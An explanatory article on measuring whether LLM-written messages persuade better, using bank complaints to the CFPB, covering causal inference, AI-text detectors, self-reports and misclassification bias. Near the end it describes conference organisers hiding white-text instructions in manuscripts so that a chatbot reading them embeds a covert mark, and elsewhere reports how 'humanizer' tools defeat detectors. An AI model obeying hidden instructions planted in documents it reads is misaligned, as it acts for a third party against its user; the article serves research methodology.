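# Measuring whether LLM-written messages persuade better when authorship and responses go unrecorded

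## What a dataset must record to compare LLM-written and human-written messages

Large language models (LLMs) are programs, such as ChatGPT, that write and rewrite text on request. People use them for job applications, funding requests, complaints and other messages that ask the reader for something. To learn from real-world data whether this help works, a researcher needs to know whether an LLM helped write each message and how the recipient responded. Large datasets rarely record both.

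A customer who thinks her American bank should refund a charge can complain through the website of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. The form has one box for what happened and another for the resolution she wants. She may fill them in herself, or give ChatGPT a rough draft and paste in its version. The bureau sends the complaint to the bank, which closes it under one of four headings. *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2024) explains them. "Closed with monetary relief" means the bank paid something. "Closed with non-monetary relief" means it solved the problem another way, for instance by changing the terms of the account. "Closed with explanation" means the customer got only reasons, and plain "closed" means she got neither relief nor reasons.

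In data like these, persuasion means a recorded decision in the sender's favour, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) counts any intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a given direction, but complaint files don't record attitudes or beliefs. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), a study of 1.1 million CFPB complaints, treats either kind of relief as success. However, a bank may refund a charge because its own records show the mistake, even if the letter is bad, so a single grant of relief is not evidence of persuasion. The evidence has to come from a difference in relief rates between otherwise similar complaints.

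The smallest table that could supply it has one row per complaint and these columns:

| Column | For the bank complaint | In the CFPB's public database |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | Whether an LLM drafted, rewrote or edited the text, in whole or in part | Missing |
| Outcome | Whether the bank gave relief | Present, as the bank's response category |
| Characteristics of the case | Product, type of problem, company, date, strength of the evidence | Mostly present; the evidence appears only as the customer describes it |
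| Characteristics of the sender | Education, first language, income, experience with complaining | Mostly missing; the zip code gives averages for her area |

### The same complaint with and without help

Y(1) is the bank's decision if the customer uses an LLM, and Y(0) is its decision on the same grievance if she does not. Each is 1 if the bank grants relief and 0 if it does not. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of the LLM on this complaint is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of that difference over many complaints. But each complaint is sent only once, so the file records only one of the two decisions, Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0), where T is 1 for an LLM-assisted complaint and 0 otherwise.

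Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, use this framework for questions such as whether watching Fox News led people to vote Republican. They define the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action with the message, among those who would not take it without the message. For complaints, the rate covers only customers whom the bank would have refused without LLM help. If 40 out of 100 complaints would win relief without an LLM and 46 would win it with one, the average effect is 6 percentage points. If using the LLM never made a complaint fail that would otherwise have succeeded, the persuasion rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%.

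To get the persuasion rate from the two averages, Jun and Lee must assume that the LLM never loses relief a customer would otherwise have won. That assumption is less safe for writing help than for many other treatments, because an LLM can pad a complaint or weaken the detail that would have persuaded the reader. If, among 100 customers, it won relief for ten and lost it for four, the average effect would still be 6 points, but the persuasion rate would be 10 out of the 60 who would not have won relief without it, or about 17%.

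Shin and Kim say a causal claim needs two identical complaints, one of them edited with an LLM, with all else constant. They think such pairs are unlikely to turn up in the data. Researchers must also decide whether "identical" means that the edited complaint keeps the same content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that LLM editing and co-writing significantly changed the content and meaning of people's essays, as well as the style. Suppose ChatGPT adds a consumer-protection rule that the customer had never heard of. The rule is part of the benefit if she wants to know whether to use ChatGPT, but a researcher who wants to know whether polish alone sways banks has to exclude it. Shin and colleagues want to measure the effect of polish, so they adjust for a numerical summary of what each complaint is about. Such an estimate can miss any benefit the customer got because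 the model changed her argument.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Do LLM-written messages persuade better?" can mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

A dataset must record how much of each message the model wrote. A yes-or-no authorship label puts a message with one corrected comma in the same group as a fully generated letter, so the estimated difference in persuasiveness depends on the mix of light and heavy help. According to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two thirds of writing requests ask the model to modify existing text, for example by editing, critiquing or summarising it. The amount of help can also affect the result. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which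 suggestions for whole paragraphs improved writing quality but suggestions for single sentences did not.

A dataset must also distinguish having a tool from using it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter generator on Freelancer.com, where workers with access used it for only about 19% of their applications. Imagine that the CFPB adds a writing button to half of its complaint forms at random. One in five customers with the button uses it, and relief in that half rises from 40% to 41%. The effect of access (the intention-to-treat effect) is 1 percentage point. If the button did nothing for customers who ignored it, the whole gain came from the fifth who used it, so the effect of use is 5 points. A regulator deciding whether to add the button needs the effect of access, but the effect of use is more helpful to a customer deciding whether to press it,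 if she resembles the people who do. Both effects would shrink if customers without the button used ChatGPT instead.

LLM users may differ from the average complainant. A lawyer who writes complaints for a living may gain nothing from an LLM, while someone who struggles with written English may gain a lot. If most users are like the second person, the effect among users is larger than the effect for the average complainant. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) therefore defines persuasion rates "on the treated", meaning only for people who received the treatment. The forward rate is the share of users who succeed with help, among those who would have failed without it. The backward rate is the share of successful users who would have failed without help. If the 100 complaints above all came from LLM users and nobody lost relief because of the help, the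 forward rate would be 6 out of 60, or 10%, and the backward rate 6 out of 46, about 13%.

Finally, a gain for one sender may disappear when everyone has the same help. An employer with one vacancy hires one person however good the cover letters are. Cui and colleagues found that tailored cover letters were much less correlated with callbacks after the tool arrived, and found no change in total hiring. Complaints are less competitive, because one refund does not rule out another. Still, a bank that treats a clear, formal letter as a sign of a determined customer would have less reason to do so once every letter looks like that. Comparing LLM users with non-users in the same month cannot reveal this change, because it affects both groups.

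### Who can see what

The sender usually knows both how she wrote the message and what came of it, but nobody routinely collects her account. Everyone else has part of the picture:

| Holder | How the message was written | How the receiver responded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Visible within its own product | Not visible |
| Receiver, such as the bank | Not visible | Visible |
| Platform with a built-in writing tool | Visible for its own tool only | Visible if the response happens on the platform |
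| CFPB's public complaint database | Not visible | Visible as a category |
| Archive of texts alone, such as published letters | Not visible | Not visible |

Chatbot companies cannot see what happens to text after a user copies it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an analysis of millions of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, lists as a limitation that its data do not show whether people put the suggested wording into their documents. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a Stanford group, one of three outside research groups that Anthropic let study its usage data that year, found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim.

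Joining a company's logs to a bank's decisions would fill both columns, but privacy rules are an obstacle. In that pilot, the outside groups never saw a conversation. They received category descriptions and counts, from samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also sets the standard that nobody should be able to match anything the company releases to information about the same person held elsewhere. Linking a chat to the complaint that came out of it would be such a match. Researchers quoted in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* object that AI companies publish only the data they want others to see. The project Guo describes pools conversations collected with users' consent, which gives outsiders an independent view of the writing. Learning whether the writing worked would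 also require a link to the receiver's records.

The bank has the complaint and its own decision, but it cannot see how the customer wrote the complaint. The bureau does not ask whether she had help writing it, which is missing from the list of information it collects in CFPB's *Publication of Consumer Response Complaint Narratives* (2023). That list ranges from names and account numbers to the desired resolution. The public sees only part of this data. CFPB's *How we use complaint data* separates the fields that anyone can see, such as the company's response, from personal information that stays private. The bureau publishes the customer's own description only if she agrees, and only after removing personal details. Shin and colleagues add that the public file does not identify the employee who handled a complaint or show which complaints came from the same customer.

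Freelancer.com's data come closest to a complete record. The site logged which workers had access to its writing tool, for which applications they clicked on it, and whether they then heard back from an employer. It could not log workers' use of ChatGPT in another window.

### Comparing people who chose for themselves

Even a complete table would not show whether LLM-written complaints persuade better, because customers choose whether to use an LLM. Those who do may differ from the rest in ways that affect their chances. This selection into use can bias the comparison in either direction. If confident, well-educated customers take up ChatGPT first, LLM-assisted complaints will do well even if the help has no effect. If people turn to it because they struggle to make their case, a simple comparison will understate the benefit. Shin and colleagues find signs of the latter. LLMs may also draw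 in people who would not otherwise have complained, and their cases may be weaker or stronger than usual.

Fixed effects, which give each group in the data its own baseline, deal with part of this. With fixed effects for the type of problem, the analyst compares an LLM-assisted complaint about a credit-report error only with other complaints about credit-report errors. Fixed effects for each person would compare a customer with herself at other times, which controls for everything about her that stays the same. Cui and colleagues can do this for freelancers, but nobody can do it with the CFPB's public file because it does not link complaints from the same customer.

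Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose relief rises from 40% to 45% in areas where people took up ChatGPT, and from 38% to 40% in areas where they did not. The method subtracts the second rise from the first and attributes the remaining 3 percentage points to ChatGPT. The two kinds of area can differ from the start, but the estimate is biased if relief would have changed by different amounts in them even without ChatGPT, for example because a bank with many customers in the first group became more generous that year.

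An instrument is a variable that shifts LLM use and affects the outcome only through that use. Shin and colleagues use two features of the customer's zip code, the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Most arguments about instruments concern the "only through" condition, called the exclusion restriction, because a violation too small to notice in the outcomes can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose 12% of complaints from well-connected areas are LLM-assisted and 8% of those from elsewhere, while relief rates are 40.4% and 40.0%. Dividing the 0.4-point gap in relief by the 4-point gap in use gives an effect of 10 percentage points. If half of the relief gap came from something else, perhaps better record-keeping in connected households, the true effect would be 5 points. The estimate also covers only customers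 whose LLM use depends on the instrument, whom economists call compliers. It excludes people who would use ChatGPT wherever they lived and people who never would.

An instrument can partly make up for a missing authorship label. Jun and Lee consider researchers who see exposure and action together, see them in separate sources, or have no data on exposure. If the instrument is as good as random and the message never backfires, the lower bound on the persuasion rate is the same in all three cases. With the imaginary writing button, relief rates of 41% and 40% give a lower bound of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, even if nobody recorded who pressed it. Without that record, however, the upper bound rises to 100%. Jun and Lee also assume that any observed exposure is measured correctly, and an authorship label guessed from the text does not meet that condition.

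### What field data add to experiments

In an experiment, the researcher decides which messages an LLM edits, so the authorship labels are correct and writers don't select themselves into using an LLM. Most of what researchers know about LLM persuasion comes from experiments, and the survey by Noels and colleagues covers only experimental studies. But the receivers in experiments often have nothing at stake. In three experiments, Shin and colleagues asked online participants to imagine handling complaints and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer monetary compensation. The participants had no budget to protect or customer to answer to, and the scale left out non-monetary relief, which counts as success in the field data. The ratings still carry some information, since participants in a pilot study were more willing to offer compensation for complaints that companies had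 compensated in reality.

Those experiments also left out real senders, since the researchers chose the complaints and told ChatGPT what to improve. A real customer writes her own prompt, may not notice when the model gets a fact wrong, and decides what to keep. The public record contains the complaints that result, along with the decisions of companies that had to pay if they agreed. The record also covers years, long enough for banks to notice LLM-assisted complaints and start treating them differently, which Shin and colleagues expect them to do as LLM use spreads.

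## Inferring who wrote a message: detectors, self-reports and provenance records

Researchers cannot go back and ask a million anonymous bank customers how they wrote their complaints. When authorship labels are missing, they usually infer them with a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. Otherwise they have to rely on writers' own reports or on traces left by the writing process.

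### How a detector turns a text into a label

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built a detector for AI-rewritten abstracts. They had an LLM rewrite 3,164 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. They then trained RoBERTa, a small open language model, on these pairs to give high scores to the rewrites and low scores to the originals. They set the threshold at the score that only 1% of 30,925 other human-written abstracts exceeded. The detector labels any new abstract that scores above this threshold "AI-rewritten".

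Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors that researchers often use, are also trained on human texts and machine-written counterparts, but on far more of them. Each labels a text as AI, mixed or human. Another family of detectors needs no such examples and instead measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model, because LLMs tend to choose likelier words than people do.

If s is the score and τ the threshold, two numbers describe how well the labels work:

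- False positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ | human-written), the share of human-written messages that the detector labels as machine-written.
- Sensitivity = Pr(s ≥ τ | LLM-assisted), the share of LLM-assisted messages that it labels as machine-written.

Raising the threshold τ lowers both the share of LLM-written messages that are flagged and the share of human-written messages that are flagged. Companies that sell detectors to universities and journals usually set it high, because a false flag can lead to a student losing a degree. A researcher comparing success rates does not accuse anyone, and a missed message may distort her estimate as much as a false flag.

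### What share of the flags are correct

Neither number tells her how far to trust a flag. That also depends on π, the share of messages that really are LLM-assisted. By Bayes' rule,

share of flags that are correct = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

The table applies this to 10,000 imaginary complaints and a detector with a false positive rate of 1%.

| LLM-assisted complaints | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Share of unflagged complaints that are LLM-assisted |
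|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 90% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 40% | 2,000 | 50 | 98% | 38% |

When hardly anyone uses an LLM, as in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, about half the flags are wrong even with a good detector. Once half of all customers use one, nearly every flag is correct, but a detector with a sensitivity of 40% misses so many LLM-assisted complaints that they make up more than a third of those it labels human-written. This biases any comparison between the two groups.

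### Tests on texts of known origin

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on the sort of text that ordinary people write. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: Amazon reviews, restaurant reviews, blog posts, news articles, résumés and excerpts from novels. Four LLMs (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length but new wording. Jabarian and Imas ran all of it through Pangram, GPTZero, a third commercial detector called OriginalityAI, and an open-source RoBERTa classifier that had learned from the output of GPT-2, a much older model. With the threshold at 0.5 for every detector, the results were:

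| Detector | False positive rate | Machine-written text missed, lowest and highest of the four LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed so little because it labelled nearly everything as machine-written.

OriginalityAI does much better in the paper's main results, where it missed at most 4.5% of the texts from any LLM in any genre. For those results, Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each detector and genre, maximizing the gap between sensitivity and false positive rate on the same texts they were testing. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. These results show the best a detector could do, but a researcher with unlabelled complaints cannot tune a threshold this way, so the fixed-threshold figures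 are a better guide for her.

Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. OriginalityAI gave no score for some of them, and GPTZero missed many more of them than of the longer passages. Pangram mostly stayed accurate, although it missed more of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Gemini. Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine-written texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most genres, and OriginalityAI missed up to 21% of the shorter texts. Pangram still caught nearly all of the long ones.

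Text that newer models write from scratch has not become much harder to detect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini-3 and Claude-Haiku-4.5. But 200 human texts is a small sample for estimating the false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still make no errors on 200 of them about one time in twenty, and it would wrongly flag 15,000 of a million human-written complaints.

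*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) reports a much larger test. It compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose LLMs that were given only a plain instruction to judge who wrote a text. On about 36,000 documents, Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Pangram's maker employs one of the authors, but the comparison doesn't particularly favour its product. At list prices, labelling 1,000 documents cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate. Labelling a million complaints at those rates would cost $376,000 or $27,000, a difference that could decide whether anyone does the study.

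Detector rankings don't carry over well from one test to the next. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also put Pangram first among seven detectors, but found that OriginalityAI caught more machine-written text and raised more false flags. Jabarian and Imas had found that, at the fixed threshold, OriginalityAI flagged text sparingly and tended to miss machine-written text.

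### Checking a detector on messages from before ChatGPT

If a researcher's data include messages sent before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, she can run the detector on them to measure false positives without relying on anyone's benchmark. Almost nobody was using an LLM then, so nearly every flag is a mistake.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on text submitted to ten cancer journals. From 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) and 0.03% of reviewers' comments. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts, far more than false positives at the earlier rate could explain. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the same check on applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero falsely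 flagged 0.8% of pre-ChatGPT applicants and Pangram 0.3%. An applicant counted as flagged if any of their five essays was, so the rates per essay were lower. These figures are for strict settings. When Isley and colleagues also accepted "mixed" labels and low-confidence flags from GPTZero, false positives per essay rose about tenfold.

In 2023, researchers reported that the detectors of the time flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. Isley and colleagues tested this on the same data and found no higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. This is good evidence about current commercial detectors, but applicants to a selective master's programme write better English than many people who complain to a bank. Anyone studying complaints should repeat the comparison, for instance by checking whether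 detectors flag more of the pre-LLM complaints from areas with many non-English speakers.

A low false-positive rate on old messages can still mislead if those messages were public. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that Pangram and GPTZero may have been trained on the published peer reviews used to test them. The CFPB's complaints are also public, so a detector trained on the old ones would look more accurate on them than on new human-written complaints. Admissions essays avoid this problem because they stay private.

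A general-purpose LLM used as a detector might also rely on dates in the text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 gave an early date as a reason in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human documents. If dates drove its verdicts, the check would be worthless, because old messages would pass on their dates alone. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, the three leading models they tried each changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose, no more than when given the same prompt twice. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less steady, switching 29 of its verdicts on who had the ideas from human to AI.

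The check also assumes that people write now as they did in 2022. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) report that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of their 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use LLMs far more than chemists do, or some may have picked up phrasing that now looks machine-written, and we can't tell which from the results on the old abstracts.

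### Why sensitivity is harder to learn

Messages from before ChatGPT contain no LLM-assisted text, so they cannot show how much of it a detector misses. A program that labelled every message "human" would make no errors on them. Isley and colleagues say they cannot estimate the miss rate in their data because they don't know which later applicants used an LLM. A researcher can have ChatGPT write some complaints and count how many the detector catches, but the share it catches depends on the model, the prompt and how much she edits the output, and she has to guess all three for the real senders.

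#### Which model people used

Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much detection depends on the model by having 23 versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the same abstracts. A detector trained on the same version it was tested on caught nearly all the rewrites. They then trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions, as happens whenever a new model comes out. Most still worked, but sensitivity fell to 27% for GPT-5 and to 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

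Complaints collected over several years contain text from many models. Running all 23 single-version detectors together caught almost all LLM rewrites, but flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. One detector trained on text from all 23 versions kept false flags below 1%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram's makers evidently also accepted more misses to keep false flags low in version 3.3.2. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but missed between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer) of rewrites. Its misses also varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. The share of flagged complaints can therefore rise or fall when complainants switch models, even if their overall use of LLMs stays the same.

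#### How much the model wrote

Karr and colleagues varied how much an LLM contributed to abstracts for the same papers. When the LLM wrote a new abstract from the body of an older paper, the detector Pangram missed 2.6% of the abstracts and GPTZero missed 15.7%. When the LLM only refined the existing abstract, Pangram missed 35.6% and GPTZero missed 62.4%.

The two detectors also label human writing edited by an LLM differently. Saha and colleagues had LLMs polish human-written peer reviews for grammar, flow and clarity, with instructions to keep the content. Pangram labelled 75% of the polished reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human and most of the rest as mixed. Each labelled about 3% as AI. Small changes in the prompt also shifted the labels. With looser instructions, the LLM sometimes added points of its own, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews as AI.

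A polished review has no single true label, so neither detector is simply wrong here. Desai and colleagues had this problem when scoring Pangram. Their benchmarks count a text as AI prose if an LLM wrote or edited any of it, and in the lightest case the LLM had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing. They left Pangram's results for edited texts out of the comparison because some of the apparent misses would be correct under Pangram's definition.

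If LLM-assisted messages include edited ones, we should therefore expect a much lower sensitivity than the 97% in the benchmarks. Suppose two thirds of LLM-assisted complaints are edited drafts, roughly the share of ChatGPT writing requests that ask for editing, and the rest are fully generated. If Pangram labelled 25% of the edited complaints and 98% of the generated ones "AI" or "mixed", as it did with peer reviews, its overall sensitivity would be about 50%. If only a third were edited drafts, it would be about 74%. Nobody knows the real proportion for complaints. Instead of labelling each message, some researchers estimate alpha, the fraction of text in a whole group of messages that a model wrote or modified.

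Desai and colleagues suggest a more informative label for single texts, asking the LLMs to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time, averaged over the four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose. If that accuracy held for complaints, which nobody has tested yet, a researcher could separate customers who had ChatGPT tidy up their own argument from those who took the argument from ChatGPT.

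#### What happened to the text afterwards

Small changes to a text can change how a detector labels it. Isley and colleagues removed leftover formatting, headers and essay questions from the admissions essays before scoring them. The clean-up changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to not AI. Published complaints have gaps where the CFPB removed personal details, and the benchmarks above don't include text with such gaps. A cautious researcher would cut similar gaps into texts of known origin and see how many labels change.

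Results on humanizers conflict. Karr and colleagues put their LLM rewrites through Undetectable AI, after which Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 96% or more. Saha and colleagues used the same company's tool on machine-written reviews, and Pangram still labelled 93% of them as AI or mixed. The two studies used different texts, settings and versions. Most people who complain to a bank have no reason to hide their use of ChatGPT, so humanizers probably matter more for job applications and coursework.

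### Asking the writers

A survey could ask senders whether they used an LLM, but this relies on truthful answers. For their 2026 paper *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed undergraduates anonymously, asking each question once about the student and once about other students. About 60% said they used AI themselves and about 90% said their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's summary, *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* Since the respondents are one another's peers, the two figures should roughly match.

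The gap could mean that students hide their own AI use or that they overestimate everyone else's. The Hechinger Report's account of the survey of 338 students compares the second possibility to heavy drinking, which students often overestimate in their peers. The researchers asked 98 other undergraduates to explain the gap. Most pointed to shame and the fear of seeming incapable, although one thought that a visible minority of users made AI use look more common than it was. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas puts the true figure close to 90%, but concedes that nobody can be sure without a record of what students do on their computers. He also expects the bias to reverse in workplaces where the boss wants people to use AI.

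Even if Imas is right, asking students about their peers corrects only the estimate of total AI use. It doesn't identify which students used AI, and a researcher needs a label for each message to compare outcomes.

Disclosure statements apply to single texts, but most writers leave them out. An analysis reported in Physics World found that 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI writing tools. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared disclosures with detector labels in a medical journal that asks authors to declare AI use. OriginalityAI flagged 195 of 7,251 articles, only six of which carried a disclosure. Another nine articles disclosed LLM help but were not flagged. They may have used too little of it to reach the detector's 10% threshold, or the detector may have missed them.

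Requiring disclosure doesn't reliably reveal who used AI. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in Nature that fewer than 25% of authors at the cancer journals disclosed using AI, even though the publisher required it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports higher rates at two computer science conferences. At ICLR, 64% of papers had a disclosure statement, and at EMNLP, which asks through a checklist, 40% did. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained the same statement word for word, so it is unlikely to describe how each group of authors worked.

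People also choose which LLM use to disclose. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which researchers said they left about half of their LLM use undisclosed, and notes that they seem more willing to disclose copy-editing than text generation. Self-reports can be useless where LLM use is against the rules. From 2023 on, every applicant in Isley and colleagues' data signed a statement that they had not used generative AI, but in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants.

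Asking the readers is not much better. Five admissions officers at the same programme judged up to 100 essays each. If GPTZero had labelled one essay AI and another human, the officers' ratings would put the two in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Watermarks and records of the writing process

A watermark is a pattern that a model deliberately puts into its text so that someone who knows the pattern can find it later. Saha and colleagues describe how the machine learning conference ICML used one in 2026. The organisers hid instructions in white text in the manuscripts they sent to reviewers. A reviewer would not notice them, but a chatbot given the file would read them and work a covert mark into the review. Because the organisers chose the mark, they could calculate how rarely it would appear by chance in a human-written review. This gives much firmer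 control of false positives than a detector's score does.

Sensitivity is still uncertain, because a review without the mark may come from someone who typed notes into the chatbot instead of uploading the file, or who edited the mark out. The method also works only if the recipient supplies a document that the writer is likely to paste into the chatbot. An employer could hide such a line in a job advertisement, but a bank that receives complaints could not, since a complaint starts from the customer's own account of what went wrong.

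Records of the writing process could show more. Karr and colleagues want universities to look at drafts and revision histories before they accuse anyone, because nobody can tell from a detector's score what the model changed. A researcher with two saved versions of a complaint could see exactly which sentences ChatGPT had altered, if she knew that it had been used between them. A log from the complaint form alone might show only that 300 words were pasted in at once, and the customer could have written them herself in another program. Freelancer.com's click logs remove that doubt, but only for use of the site's own tool.

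## How wrong authorship labels distort the estimated effect

A researcher can run a detector over a set of complaints and compare how often flagged and unflagged ones result in relief. Some labels are wrong, so each group contains complaints that belong in the other. The true gap is the difference she would find with perfect labels. Even the true gap may not equal the LLM's effect, because people who use an LLM may differ in other ways from those who don't. Wrong labels add a separate distortion, which can make the observed gap too small, too large or the wrong sign.

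### Errors unrelated to success

In the simplest case, the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. The human-written complaints it wrongly flags succeed as often as other human-written ones, and the LLM-assisted complaints it misses succeed as often as those it catches. Statisticians call this non-differential error. *Mis-classified, Binary, Endogenous Regressors* (DiTraglia and García-Jimeno, 2015) explains that the label then adds no information about the outcome once the true value is known.

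Let p₁ be the success rate of LLM-assisted messages and p₀ that of human-written ones. Let A be the share of flags that are right and B the share of non-flags that are right. Each group's success rate is then a weighted average:

- flagged messages: A × p₁ + (1 − A) × p₀
- unflagged messages: (1 − B) × p₁ + B × p₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (A + B − 1) × (p₁ − p₀).

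If the detector does better than chance, A + B − 1 lies between 0 and 1. The observed gap is therefore smaller than the true one but has the same sign, which econometricians call attenuation.

Suppose LLM-assisted messages succeed 50% of the time and human-written ones 40%, and the detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of 10,000 messages are LLM-assisted, the detector flags 600 of them, along with 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones. So 600 of the 690 flagged messages are labeled correctly (87.0%), as are 8,910 of the 9,310 unflagged ones (95.7%). The labeling errors multiply the true gap by 0.870 + 0.957 − 1 = 0.827, so the estimate is 8.3 points instead of 10. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of LLM use.

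| LLM-assisted messages | Flags that are right | Non-flags that are right | Observed gap (true gap: 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.7% | 99.6% | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 8.3 points |
| 50% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 7.0 points |
| 90% | 99.8% | 21.6% | 2.1 points |

Wrong labels shrink the estimated gap in persuasiveness between LLM-written and human-written messages, mainly through human-written messages flagged as LLM-written when LLM use is rare, and through LLM-written messages that go unflagged when it is common. A researcher who estimated the gap separately for each year could see it grow and then shrink as LLM use spread from 1% to 90% of messages, even if the true gap never changed. She might conclude that banks had learned to discount LLM-written complaints.

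Controls can make attenuation worse, because the formula applies within each group that the analysis compares. With fixed effects for each person, the estimate depends only on people whose label changes from one message to another. If someone uses ChatGPT for every message, every change in their label is an error.

More data does not help either. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, show that if researchers treat machine-made labels as correct, their confidence intervals have the right width but the wrong centre. In a very large dataset, the interval can be narrow and exclude the true value. One of their examples, which Gao (2026) summarises in *AI/ML Generated Regressors*, uses 16,315 job advertisements from San Diego. A language model labelled each one as offering remote work or not, with 99% accuracy.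 In a regression on those labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 44% more, but the corrected estimate was about 90%. Remote jobs were so rare that, even with this accuracy, many of the advertisements the model labelled remote were not. In a check of 1,000 advertisements, it labelled 26 as remote, 9 of them wrongly.

### Errors related to success

Detectors classify messages by their writing, which also affects whether a message succeeds. Labelling errors are therefore likely to be related to the outcome, even among messages with the same true authorship. This is called differential error, and it can make LLM-written and human-written messages appear to differ in success rate when they do not.

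In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages, 500 are LLM-assisted and succeed 38% of the time. Of the 9,500 human-written messages, 1,900 are polished and succeed 50% of the time, while the other 7,600 succeed 35% of the time. Human-written messages therefore also succeed 38% of the time overall, so the true gap is zero.

The detector catches 300 of the LLM-assisted messages. It also wrongly flags 57 of the polished human messages (3%) and none of the plain ones. The 357 flagged messages succeed 39.9% of the time and the other 9,643 succeed 37.9% of the time. LLM-assisted messages appear to have a 2-point advantage because the detector mislabeled some of the best human writing as LLM-assisted. Its overall false positive rate is only 0.6%, about as low as good commercial detectors achieve in tests, so a good benchmark result does not rule out this bias.

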